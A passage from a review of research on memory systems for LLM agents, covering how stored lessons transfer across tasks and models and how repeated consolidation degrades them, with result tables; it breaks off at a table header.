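More general forms transferred better, but the differences are small. Kim and colleagues report that insights gave a gain of 3.7 points when the agent had three chances at each task. The gain for a single attempt was 1.9 points, or about nine more tasks out of some 490. More than half of that gain came from the astrophysics benchmark, where success rose from 5.9 to 11.9 per cent. Raw trajectories made almost no difference on average and lowered single-attempt success on three of the six benchmarks. Two other models were tested with insights from their own runs. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.0 points per attempt and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.2.

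To find out what had transferred, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to read runs in which the agent solved a task it had failed without memory. Most of the useful content was about how to work: inspect the code before editing it, make small changes, write a quick test, and follow the required output format. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5 per cent of the benefits. This is plausible, since a Linux command line works the same way in a puzzle and in a large software project. But the agent probably solved some of these tasks by chance, and GPT-5 could have credited a lesson for those successes too.

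In one published example, an agent without memory failed to fix a bug in Django, a system for building websites, but succeeded when given advice about writing short tests, drawn from a programming puzzle. The agent also edited a different file on the successful run, so the advice may not have been the reason it succeeded.

Kim and colleagues also compared more and less specific insights. They had a model guess the original task from each insight, and treated the insight as specific if the guess was close. On three of the benchmarks, the success rate was 53.4 per cent with the least specific 30 per cent of insights and 52.3 per cent with the most specific 30 per cent. This supports the idea that general advice transfers better, but the difference is about three tasks.

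Lessons from other benchmarks even helped more than ReasoningBank's lessons from the same benchmark. On those three benchmarks, with three attempts per task, the agent scored 58.4 per cent without memory, 60.1 with ReasoningBank and 63.0 with lessons from other benchmarks. But ReasoningBank held only 97 items, while the bank of lessons from other benchmarks held 431. Kim and colleagues found that larger banks generally led to better results, so the difference may be due to the bank's size as well as the variety of its sources.

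General advice could also mislead the agent. In a task to train a navigation program, the agent retrieved an insight about checking that all the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. It used this advice to justify a short trial run instead of the full training, and failed the task. In another case, the agent applied a workflow for writing a new R file to a C++ project, where it overwrote existing files without checking their structure.

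Kim and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by having the model choose among 20 candidates or rewrite the retrieved insights for the task. Choosing scored 59.8 per cent and rewriting scored 60.8, both lower than the 63.0 from similarity search alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily predict at the start of a long task which knowledge it will need.

These experiments compare lessons from other benchmarks with no lessons, so they do not show how much the lessons' content matters. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests this on a sequence of research tasks about energy systems. Before each task, the agent received all the notes from its earlier tasks, a shuffled version of them, or nothing. The unshuffled notes had little advantage over the shuffled ones with Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.4, and did worse than them with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some failures, the agent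 applied an earlier lesson too strongly or replaced a robust solution with one that overfitted the available data.

### From chores to science and from questions to claims

*Use and Disuse* covers two larger changes of task, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first, agents learned from household chores in ALFWorld and then attempted experiments in ScienceWorld. In the second, they learned to answer questions in HotpotQA and then moved to FEVER, where an agent must decide whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. The tasks in each pair are more alike than their subjects suggest, since ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are both text games, and HotpotQA and FEVER both involve searching Wikipedia.

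The paper introduces Hippocam, a system that repeatedly condenses its history into facts and lessons and can reopen the original messages for detail. The table compares it with six other systems. In the "frozen" columns, agents use only memory from the first domain. In the other columns, they also learn in the second domain, starting either with no memory or with their memory from the first. ScienceWorld scores are average progress through a task, and FEVER scores are the percentage of correct answers.

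| System | ScienceWorld, frozen | ScienceWorld, empty start → earlier memory | FEVER, frozen | FEVER, empty start → earlier memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 48.8 | | 59.3 | |
| HiAgent | 42.7 | 49.6 → 49.7 | 61.8 | 57.9 → 52.1 |
| Mem0 | 51.7 | 50.7 → 22.6 | 59.9 | 57.9 → 57.9 |
| A-Mem | 42.1 | 73.9 → 65.9 | 55.8 | 55.8 → 55.8 |
| Letta | 40.8 | 59.3 → 54.5 | 59.9 | 69.8 → 59.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 53.3 | 48.6 → 37.4 | 55.8 | 57.9 → 55.8 |
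| ACE | 62.7 | 52.5 → 66.5 | 57.9 | 61.8 → 63.8 |
| Hippocam | 78.9 | 55.9 → 75.1 | 61.8 | 53.9 → 59.9 |

Among agents that kept learning, only two systems benefited from earlier memory in both task changes. Hippocam gained 19.2 points on ScienceWorld and 6.0 on FEVER. ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice that a model revises after each task, gained 14.0 points on ScienceWorld and 2.0 on FEVER. When its memory was frozen, ACE also did well on ScienceWorld but scored slightly below the no-memory baseline on FEVER.

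On ScienceWorld, ReasoningBank's household lessons raised the score by 4.5 points when the bank was frozen. But an agent that started with those lessons and added science lessons scored 11.2 points lower than one that started with an empty bank. Mem0 shows the same pattern, with a drop of 28.1 points. Old lessons may have crowded out the new ones, as in the BabyAI experiments, but the paper does not isolate the cause. The comparison also includes fewer matched tasks for these two systems than for the others.

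On FEVER, Hippocam's agent scored 59.9 per cent when it started with earlier memory and 53.9 per cent when it started with an empty memory. Most of that six-point gain came from the empty start lowering the score, since the model scored 59.3 per cent with no memory. The gain also shrank to two points with a different method of extracting answers from the model's output. Most of the model's errors involved claims with insufficient evidence, and the paper suggests that experience of answering questions helped little with those.

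These results all come from single runs, and the systems did not use equal amounts of computation. The frozen ScienceWorld test, for example, cost $2.27 with Hippocam and $0.10 with ReasoningBank. The large ScienceWorld gains show that a memory can transfer to a different setting, but not how much of Hippocam's advantage comes from how it stores lessons and how much from extra calls to the model.

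### Ten environments in sequence

Interference can build up more over a longer sequence. *LifeMem* covers ten environments in five groups: household and science games, software tools, web search and shopping, databases, and web browsing. The memory came from more than 12,000 training tasks. The trajectories were taken from existing datasets and from GPT-4.1, so most of the memory was not the tested agent's own experience.

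Synapse, the earlier method that retrieves whole trajectories, usually solved fewer ALFWorld games once its bank also held experience from other tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it solved 65 of the 134 test games after learning from ALFWorld alone. The number rose to 68 after ScienceWorld, a related game that may have helped slightly. It then fell to 56 after two sets of tool-use tasks and to 54 after web search and shopping, before recovering to 60 by the end.

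*LifeMem* attributes such losses to irrelevant trajectories from other environments, and its system tries to avoid the losses by storing both raw trajectories and general rules. A model groups trajectories that follow the same procedure, even if they come from different environments, and distills each group into a set of rules, which the paper calls a skill. For each task, the system retrieves raw trajectories only from the same environment, along with the skills of the groups they belong to. The agent can then copy exact commands that suit its environment from the trajectories and take broader advice from the skills, which can draw on other environments.

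After the whole sequence, this system had the highest average success with all three models tested.

| Model | No memory | Best other memory system | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-exp | 41.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 43.3 | 46.5 |

LifeMem's backward transfer was also positive on average, between +3.1 and +6.7 per cent. These are relative changes, not percentage points. On ALFWorld, for instance, GPT-4o-mini's +14.7 per cent means a rise from about 51 to 58 per cent of games solved.

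An agent could show positive backward transfer and still do worse than it did without memory. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple browser tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-exp solved 45 of 48 tasks without memory and 31 with LifeMem. Backward transfer was still +3.3 per cent, because the agent had solved even fewer before it learned the last set of tasks. The other memory systems did about as badly with this model. *AdMem* (2026) reports similar harm with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a stream of tasks. Adding Agent Workflow Memory or a simple memory of procedures often lowered the agent's performance, when lessons from other tasks confused it more than they helped.

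In familiar environments, raw trajectories helped LifeMem more than skills did. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 42.8 per cent with trajectories alone, 37.6 with skills alone and 44.1 with both. This is one reason to keep the raw trajectories after distilling them.

Skills mattered more on unfamiliar tasks. LifeMem's memory contained nothing from FEVER, but it included HotpotQA, which uses the same search commands. GPT-4o-mini judged 49 of 100 FEVER claims correctly with this memory, 47 with skills alone and 40 without memory. On 50 airline-service tasks, where the closest stored experience came from a retail service, the agent solved 19 with either the full memory or skills alone, and 16 without memory. With the same model, the agent did worse on both tests using Synapse than using no memory. In one FEVER run, Synapse retrieved trajectories from a tool-use benchmark, and the agent copied commands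 that did not exist in its environment.

These results depend partly on the order of the training tasks. The main experiment grouped similar environments and ordered tasks roughly from easier to harder. When the tasks arrived in random order, LifeMem's average with GPT-4o-mini fell from 44.1 to 39.6 per cent, only slightly above ExpeL at 39.4 and Synapse at 39.2. Adding new trajectories in batches of five of the same kind raised LifeMem's score to 41.6. With DeepSeek-V3.2-exp, random order lowered LifeMem's score from 48.0 to 44.3, still more than two points ahead of the other memory systems.

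## Do lessons written by one model help another?

The model that reads a stored lesson may not be the one that wrote it. Users may keep a memory bank when they move to a newer model, and some systems send different tasks to different models to save money.

Some lessons should transfer to another model. For example, "Objects can only be cleaned at a sink basin" is a fact about ALFWorld, so it holds for any model that plays the game. Kim and colleagues likewise expected their coding lessons to work for other models, because most of the lessons concern the test environment and good working practice.

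Other lessons may reflect the model that wrote them more than the environment. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a lesson can carry its writer's preferred strategies and habitual shortcuts, which may not suit another model. A lesson can also omit whatever its writer does without being told. For example, a model that always rereads the task before putting an object down never misses the word "clean" in the task. It therefore has no such failure to write a lesson about, and a model without that habit gets no warning.

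Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rosetta Memory* that models differ in the memories they write and in how they read them. Models that processed the same material produced different answers, and rewordings of the same memory led different reading models to different answers. However, these memories held evidence for a single question rather than lessons for later tasks.

### Rules for a simulated bank

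The clearest evidence of transfer in both directions comes from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which uses the 97 banking customer-service tasks of τ-bench. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another model and changes records in a database. The agent has to search about 700 documents for the bank's policies, and it succeeds if the final database is correct.

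Mistral Large, an open-weights model, and Claude Sonnet 5 each built a memory bank by going through all 97 tasks four times. After a failure, the model received the verified sequence of actions and wrote a rule in the form "WHEN the customer does this, THEN take these actions". Software rejected any rule that left out a decisive detail, such as a product name or an amount. Tablan and colleagues then froze each bank and let the other model search it while attempting the same tasks four times each.

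The main measure, pass^1, is the average success rate of a single attempt. A task solved in three of four attempts contributes 0.75 to the average. Without memory, Mistral succeeded in 25 of 388 attempts, a score of 0.064.

| Model | No memory | Other model's lessons | Own lessons, average of four rounds | Own lessons, fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.289 | 0.170 | 0.237 |
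| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 0.397 | 0.495 |

Sonnet's lessons raised Mistral's score by 0.224 (95 per cent interval 0.160 to 0.289), and Mistral's lessons raised Sonnet's score by 0.066 (0.018 to 0.119). Tablan and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing 97 tasks at random with replacement, keeping the four attempts at each task together. The intervals therefore reflect variation in the choice of tasks but not variation between runs, and each model built its bank of lessons only once.

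Mistral scored 0.289 with Sonnet's lessons and 0.170 with its own, but the comparison is uneven. The 0.170 includes a first round that began with an empty bank, whereas Sonnet's bank was complete from the start. By the fourth round, Mistral had reached 0.237 with its own lessons. A fair test would have given Mistral its own finished bank, also frozen, but Tablan and colleagues did not run one. Sonnet did better with its own lessons than with Mistral's, even when the first round is included.

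Mistral gained more than Sonnet largely because it had more to learn. While building its bank, Sonnet solved 49 tasks that Mistral had never solved without memory, whereas Mistral solved only seven that Sonnet had never solved without memory. On these tasks, Mistral succeeded in 61 of 196 attempts (about 31 per cent) and Sonnet in 9 of 28 (about 32 per cent). The two rates could easily be similar by coincidence, since the interval for Sonnet runs from 5 to 63 per cent and four of its nine successes came from one task. According to the published results for each task, Mistral solved 30 of its 49 tasks at least once and Sonnet four of its seven.

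In the same results, Mistral with Sonnet's lessons solved nine tasks that it had never solved alone and that Sonnet had failed in all four rounds. On three of the nine, Mistral succeeded at least three times out of four. Sonnet presumably wrote the useful rules from the verified solutions it received after failing, so it passed on correct answers that it had not worked out itself.

Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, argue that the bank is more than a cache of answers. They point out that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent must recognise when a rule applies. They also cite the transfer between models, but this is less persuasive because a cache of answers would also help any model that could read it.

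The lessons apparently did little for tasks other than the ones they came from. Late in the first round, the agent could search rules from most of the other tasks. Yet in that round Mistral solved only 9 of the 97 tasks, compared with 6 without memory, and Sonnet solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test new types of task.

### When a stronger model's lessons lower the score

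Chang and colleagues found that lessons written by another model could hurt a model's performance. They tested small models from 2024 on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. For mathematics, the lessons came from 1,000 problems in each set and the test used 500 others. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets.

| Reader | No memory | Own lessons | Lessons from Qwen2.5-32B | MemCollab |
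|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 59.8 | 55.0 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7 | 45.6 | 36.3 | 53.9 |

Both models improved on average with their own lessons and got worse with those of the larger model. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell entirely because of HumanEval, a programming set, where its score dropped from 42.7 to 34.1 per cent. Its scores on two of the other sets rose slightly. Llama-3-8B's largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 73.0 to 56.6 per cent. Its own lessons had also lowered that score, to 63.2 per cent, so the drop cannot be entirely due to the lessons coming from another model.

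MemCollab tries to keep lessons free of the habits of the model that writes them by comparing several models' attempts at the same problem. It uses the strongest model's attempt as the reference, unless that attempt failed and another succeeded. The strongest model then compares the reference with each of the other attempts and writes a lesson on what to do and what to avoid. In a published example, one attempt at a probability problem wrongly treated two events as independent while the other worked through the dependent cases, and the lesson recorded only that difference.

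Comparing different models' attempts is meant to filter out habits that made no difference to the outcome. This works best when one attempt succeeds and the other fails. If both succeed, the remaining differences may be stylistic. If every model fails, the strongest model's wrong attempt still serves as the reference.

Much of the benefit for Qwen2.5-7B came from comparing two attempts, even when it had produced both. Its average was 67.5 per cent when Chang and colleagues compared two of its own attempts, and 71.6 per cent when they used two models. The second model mattered more for Llama-3-8B, which scored only 45.0 per cent when its own attempts were compared.

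MemCollab also labels each lesson with the two models whose comparison produced it, and lets a model retrieve only lessons from comparisons that included it. A newly released model would have no lessons to retrieve until it had attempted some of the training problems.

### Shared experience on GAIA

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in which shared memory did more harm than good. The experiment used GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading documents and running code. Three agents, one for each level of difficulty, built memories from 165 practice questions and could retrieve lessons from one another's memories.

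Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 145 of the 301 test questions correctly. It answered 157 with XferAgent, but only 126 to 143 with the five competing memory systems, which included ReasoningBank and Mem0. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and a difference of two to six questions could be chance, but the largest drop, of 19 questions, is harder to dismiss. With the weaker Qwen3-Next-80B, one competing system raised the score from 83 to 87, and the other four lowered it.

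These results provide little evidence on whether one model's lessons help another, because the three agents appear to have run on the same model. They differed in the tasks they had seen. The losses resemble those in the REM experiments, where the stronger agents also did worse with lessons from past runs.

XferAgent gives each agent a local store of detailed lessons from its own runs and access to a shared store, which holds versions of lessons without the original question, the answer or the full record. It merges two shared lessons only if they are similar and both come from successes or both from failures. If a new lesson matches several existing ones, XferAgent merges it only when the best match is clearly closer than the next.

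The system then uses results to decide which shared lessons suit a particular agent:

```
score = (z + κ × p) / (n + κ)
```

Here n is the number of tasks for which this agent has received the lesson, z is the number of those tasks it solved, p is the lesson's score among other agents, and κ sets how much p counts. If κ is 2, as in the ALFWorld tests, and p is 0.8, the score starts at 0.8. If the agent solves only one of four tasks with the lesson, the score falls to (1 + 2 × 0.8) / (4 + 2), or 0.43. The formula can demote a lesson that works for other agents but not for this one, but it doesn't identify the habit that makes the lesson unsuitable.

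This ranking seems to matter, because without it XferAgent answered 145 GAIA questions correctly, the same number as with no memory. It got 153 right with only shared lessons and 141 with only local lessons.

For ALFWorld, Li and colleagues instead had the model that used the lessons write them from another model's runs. Qwen3.5-9B produced 90 trajectories, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B turned them into lessons. The larger model completed 243 of 274 games with XferAgent and 232 without memory. Two competing systems reached 242, so the improvement did not depend on XferAgent's design.

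Yang and colleagues instead adapt the wording to the model that will read it. They train two small language models, one to tidy what a model writes and one to present it to the next model, using a short profile of each. From the same stored facts about two film directors, the system gave GPT-5.4 nano a terse list and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of evidence. On 159 HotpotQA questions, the share of exact answers fell from 50.9 to 30.8 per cent when every model had the same profile. Yang and colleagues did not test whether such rewriting helps with lessons kept for later tasks.

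### Lessons exchanged between coding models

Kim and colleagues changed both the model that wrote the lessons and the type of task. Their agents read lessons from other coding benchmarks. Such lessons had brought a small gain when the same model wrote and read them. The table gives average success per attempt on three benchmarks.

| Reader | No memory | Another model's lessons | Own lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
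| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 (from DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8 (from Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (from GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (from GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

Every average rose, but the gains from another model's lessons were 0.3 to 1.5 points, or roughly one to four tasks. Scores on some individual benchmarks fell. GPT-5-mini, for instance, resolved 62.3 per cent of the software issues without memory and 60.7 per cent with Qwen3-Coder's lessons.

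A model's own lessons were best or tied for best in all three rows. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that lessons are somewhat biased towards the model that wrote them, but the differences are so small that the pattern is suggestive at most.

### GPT-6 Astra's notes on controlling a robot

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. The model practised each of 26 tasks up to 15 times. After each attempt, it rewrote a page of notes on how to do the task, how to tell when it was complete, and how to recover from mistakes. Yao and colleagues then froze the notes and gave them to two weaker models.

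The test had 130 episodes, five for each task, in scenes not used in practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 31 episodes without the practice notes and 70 with them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 1 to 17, and Astra itself from 79 to 106. With or without the notes, the models had a list of the task's stages, written from one demonstration, so the gains come from the notes alone.

DeepSeek's remaining failures included a mistake that the notes did not address. When lifting an object, it sometimes set the gripper to about the object's measured width, so the fingers touched it without squeezing. It did this in 19 per cent of its lifting commands over 24 pairs of episodes, compared with 5 per cent for Astra, which usually closed the gripper fully but never wrote this down.

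The example is consistent with the idea that a model writing notes leaves out what it already does without being told. Showing that the omission caused DeepSeek's failures would require adding the missing instruction and repeating the test. Yao and colleagues leave it to future work to write notes that state such habits.

### What could explain the mixed results

The content of the lessons is one plausible explanation. The bank's rules and the robot notes gave the reader facts about its environment that it could not easily have known, while many of the mathematics lessons were about how to reason. But the studies that found large gains also tested the reader on familiar tasks. Tablan and colleagues reused the same 97 tasks, and Yao and colleagues used the same 26 tasks in new scenes, whereas Chang and colleagues used new problems and Kim and colleagues used different benchmarks. None of these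 experiments separates the effect of a lesson's content from that of its similarity to the test tasks.

Room for improvement also matters, but it does not guarantee a gain. Mistral started at 6.4 per cent and gained a lot, but Llama-3-8B started at 27.4 per cent on the harder mathematics set and fell to 18.8 per cent with the larger model's lessons. In the robot tests, DeepSeek had more room for improvement than Gemini but gained less, probably because it could not carry out the advice as well.

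The main comparisons also lack a control with irrelevant text of the same length, so the lessons' content may not account for all of the gains.

The information used to write the lessons may matter most. Sonnet and Mistral exchanged rules based on verified solutions, and most agents never receive such solutions. Tablan and colleagues also had Mistral write lessons when it knew only whether each attempt had succeeded. Its score rose from 0.064 to 0.103, compared with 0.170 when it saw the solutions. They did not give those weaker lessons to Sonnet.

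## Rewriting lessons as experience accumulates

If software only adds to a memory bank, the bank fills with near-copies of the same advice. Many systems therefore use consolidation, in which a model rewrites or merges stored items into more general lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tests what happens when a model repeats this step many times. In several of its experiments, the lessons helped at first and then became less useful, and some agents ended up doing worse than without memory.

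### How a condition disappears

In each round of consolidation, the model reads its current lessons and one or more new trajectories, then writes replacement lessons. The software saves these over the old ones, and the next round starts from them. With S for the lessons and U for the update, as before, 200 rounds look like this:

```
S1   = U(S0,   batch 1)
S2   = U(S1,   batch 2)
...
S200 = U(S199, batch 200)
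```

Batch 1 appears only in the first line, so a detail from it has to survive 199 more rewrites to reach S200. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the detail, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving them all. These numbers are only illustrative, and a later batch can also bring back a lost detail.

The project page for *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* suggests why rewritten lessons lose specific facts. The model generates each new lesson rather than copying the evidence, but the next round of rewriting uses that lesson as the record. Details such as a colour or a container are the hardest to predict from the surrounding text, so they are the most likely to be lost. The lessons then drift towards the model's prediction of what a good lesson looks like. The examples below fit this explanation, although the experiments measure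 the results of rewriting and not the drift itself.

In one run of ExpeL on ALFWorld, GPT-5-nano updated the list of insights 200 times. The table paraphrases the top insight at three points in the run.

| Round | Votes | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | If the task is to examine one object with another, find both and use the direct command. Move an object only if that fails. |
| 80 | 46 | Choose the simplest action that advances the current sub-goal, with the fewest detours. |
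| 200 | 99 | Choose actions that advance the current sub-goal using the nearest suitable object, and check what they require first. |

The first version of the lesson begins with a condition for when the agent should use it. By round 80 the condition is gone, and by round 200 the advice would suit almost any task and rules out almost nothing. Its vote count still rose. In ExpeL, even an edit that replaces the idea adds to the count, so 99 votes mostly show that the model kept changing the lesson.

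A lesson can lose detail as it is rewritten, even when the evidence never changes. The researchers showed GPT-5-mini the same puzzle task, recolouring the largest object, for 50 rewrites in a row. The first version of its lesson included "max size" as an example of what to measure. The fiftieth was an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute.

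In another case, GPT-5.4 wrote a lesson about puzzles in which only the objects inside a frame remain. The original version covered puzzles that also mirror those objects. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the last version replaced recolouring with moving the objects to a new position. All three variants occur, but no version of the lesson covered more than one.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

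These puzzles come from ARC-AGI Stream, a set generated for the study. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside the frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring the objects or adding a border. The model sees examples and writes a program that makes the change.

In the best-known result, researchers gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, had it consolidate them into lessons, and tested it on the same puzzles again. The body of the paper reports that accuracy fell to 54 per cent, which means GPT-5.4 failed on about 46 per cent. The abstract instead gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, and the project page gives both versions. The repeat experiments support the version in the body. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 55.8 per cent when GPT-5.4 consolidated the solutions as a stream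 and 70.0 per cent when it consolidated them in batches.

The starting figure of 100 per cent is less reliable. The researchers also tested the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, and it averaged 58.5 per cent on them. If the 33 included the original 19, and GPT-5.4 always solved those, the average would be at least 79 per cent. It therefore probably solved some of the 19 partly by luck, and would have failed a few of them in a rerun even without memory.

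The larger set gives better evidence of harm.

| Memory | Average success per attempt (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass of consolidation | 55.1 | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5 | 20 of 33 |

A model that solves a puzzle half the time has about one chance in a thousand of failing it ten times in a row, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the 11 puzzles lost after the first pass of consolidation. The average hardly moved because GPT-5.4 became more reliable on the other 22, which it must have solved about 83 per cent of the time to average 55.1 per cent over all 33. After ten passes, much of that improvement had also disappeared.

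A published run shows how a stored lesson can make a model fail a puzzle it can otherwise solve. After ten passes through 19 puzzles of all six kinds, GPT-5.4's memory held a single entry, about keeping the objects inside a frame and hollowing them out. The model then attempted a puzzle that required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, it wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the entry in its input, its program searched for a frame, returned an empty grid and failed all ten.

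### Rise and fall in the text games and the online shop

On ScienceWorld, the agent's score rose for about the first 20 updates, then fell, ending below the no-memory baseline after the hundredth. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini made 20 passes through records of 485 attempts. Its average score on 44 test cases was 7.5 after the first pass, −7.7 after the tenth and −8.7 after the twentieth (ScienceWorld scores can be negative).

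A detail lost from the lessons can later return, as happened in this run. After the first pass, one lesson recommended using a lighter if the stove is broken. After the tenth, none of the ten lessons mentioned a broken stove, and two were word-for-word repeats of others. The advice was back after the twentieth pass, but the score had not recovered.

On WebShop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 with workflows from 8 example runs but 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same as with no memory.

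In a separate test on WebShop, the researchers traced some of the harm to one workflow. GPT-5.4-mini had written eight workflows from 128 perfect purchases, and the last was to keep turning the pages of search results until a suitable product appears. It did not specify what makes a product suitable or when to stop. When the researchers deleted only this workflow, GPT-5.4-mini completed 14 of 50 purchases instead of 7, GPT-5-mini completed 23 instead of 18, and both turned fewer than half as many pages. These are single runs, so the smaller gain could be chance, but the change in page-turning is large. Further consolidation did not remove the faulty workflow. After two more passes, the memory had grown to 16 workflows, but the new ones mostly restated the old ones for shoes, electronics and other kinds of product.

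In the ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 distilled ten lessons from 768 successful runs in a single step. GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times, reading six more runs each time. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 used the lessons to play 48 games.

| Agent | Games won, no memory | Best result | After 200 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35 (after 20 rewrites) | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 35 (after 20 rewrites) | 16 |
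| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 41 (before any rewriting) | 22 |

By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons included an instruction to light up the target with a desk lamp, which only 8 of the 48 games require. Useful advice had disappeared, such as that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. This is the most direct comparison between lessons distilled once and lessons rewritten repeatedly, but it is flawed because a much smaller model did the rewriting. Still, a weak rewriting model cannot explain every decline, because GPT-5.4 wrote the lessons itself in the test on the 19 puzzles.

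### Same trajectories, different lessons

The researchers also kept the trajectories fixed and changed only how the model received them. The lessons were most useful when the model consolidated one kind of task at a time, less useful when it consolidated all the trajectories together, and least useful when the trajectories arrived as a stream with an update after each batch. Because the trajectories were the same, the differences must come from the consolidation. An agent in everyday use gets its experience as a stream, unless the software stores and sorts it first.

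Larger batches reduced the damage on ARC-AGI Stream. After 400 steps, GPT-5.4's accuracy on test puzzles was 43.2 per cent when it consolidated after every puzzle and 59.0 per cent when it consolidated 32 at a time. Without memory it scored 38.6 per cent, less than with any consolidation schedule. Keeping the trajectories gave much higher accuracy, 76.6 per cent with the solutions stored as code and 70.4 per cent with descriptions in plain language. These are averages over ten runs.

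The researchers argue that the problem is general. They tested seven memory systems with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5, and each fell from its peak in at least one setting. This is weak evidence, because almost any series of noisy scores ends below its highest point. Stronger evidence comes from four models that managed their own notes through a coding agent and could inspect, revise or delete anything. All four improved on their no-memory scores and then declined. GLM 5.2 fell back to its no-memory level and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below it, while the other two kept some of their gains. Input length does not seem to be the cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points.

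### Three faults in the rewriting

The paper uses "misgrouping" for the fault of merging trajectories that don't belong together. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote an entry for puzzles in which only the objects inside a frame remain. The entry explains this correctly, but adds that if an object outside the frame has the same shape as one inside, the centre of the inner object should be marked with the outer object's colour. Matching shapes and marking by colour belong to other kinds of puzzle, and no puzzle in the set combines them with a frame.

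GPT-5.4 often mixed different kinds of puzzles together when it had to consolidate after every eight. When it could choose, it kept examples of all six kinds separately, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. The model could therefore tell the kinds apart, given enough examples. An agent that must write a lesson after every batch has to group the evidence before it has seen enough to do so reliably.

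In a related case, the researchers let GPT-5.4 learn from failed attempts as well, hoping it would delete bad entries from its memory. But two of the five entries in the final memory described a rule for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, which none of the puzzles has. The researchers traced this rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs and that the model had mistaken for a deliberate step.

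The paper uses the term "interference" for lessons that lose the conditions under which they apply and then mislead the agent on other tasks. For example, a ScienceWorld entry for all tasks that involve a change of state recommends a lighter, a fire source or an oven, which is sensible for boiling but wrong for freezing. The researchers compared two memories over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. One agent consolidated only the runs from its current task, while the other consolidated all runs so far into one store. The agent with the combined store scored 203 points lower in total, or about 14 points per task if the total covers all 15. According to a language model's grading of the entries, the combined store accumulated overgeneral lessons at about five times the rate of the separate ones, and useless lessons at about twenty times the rate.

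Overfitting is the opposite error, in which a lesson describes its examples too closely. One ALFWorld lesson is to put a mug in the cabinet as soon as it is hot. Other heating tasks involve other objects and end at a countertop, shelf or side table, so the lesson is useless for most of them. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model examples of one kind of puzzle, its accuracy stayed steady on exact repeats but collapsed on slightly different puzzles of the same kind.

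### ACE and the sudden collapse

Lessons can also be lost in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on AppWorld with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps its lessons in one document and has a model rewrite the whole document at each step. At step 60 the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without any memory.

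This is a single case, but the ALFWorld experiments contain a similar one. In a second long run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into a single ten-step procedure covering every type of chore. As a result, the three Qwen3.5 agents won 6, 10 and 13 fewer games, and the largest model had the largest drop. All three still did better than without memory, so a collapse does not always eliminate the benefit.

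Zhang and colleagues (not the developers of ADAMEM) propose a remedy called ACE, the playbook system that did well in the move from household chores to science. ACE stores its advice as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one call to the model draws lessons from the run, and another turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook. The software removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, either after each update or only when the playbook gets too long for the model's input. Because no call rewrites the whole playbook, one bad response cannot erase it.

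Zhang and colleagues report that ACE achieves average gains of 10.6 per cent over other methods on agent tasks. Its small edits protect old lessons but don't make new ones any better. The entry about the hot mug, for example, comes from a run of ACE.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* compares ACE and two other systems with a simpler memory that stores a record of each run and never combines the records. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games won, averaged over four repeats.

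| Model | No memory | All records | 16 records | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
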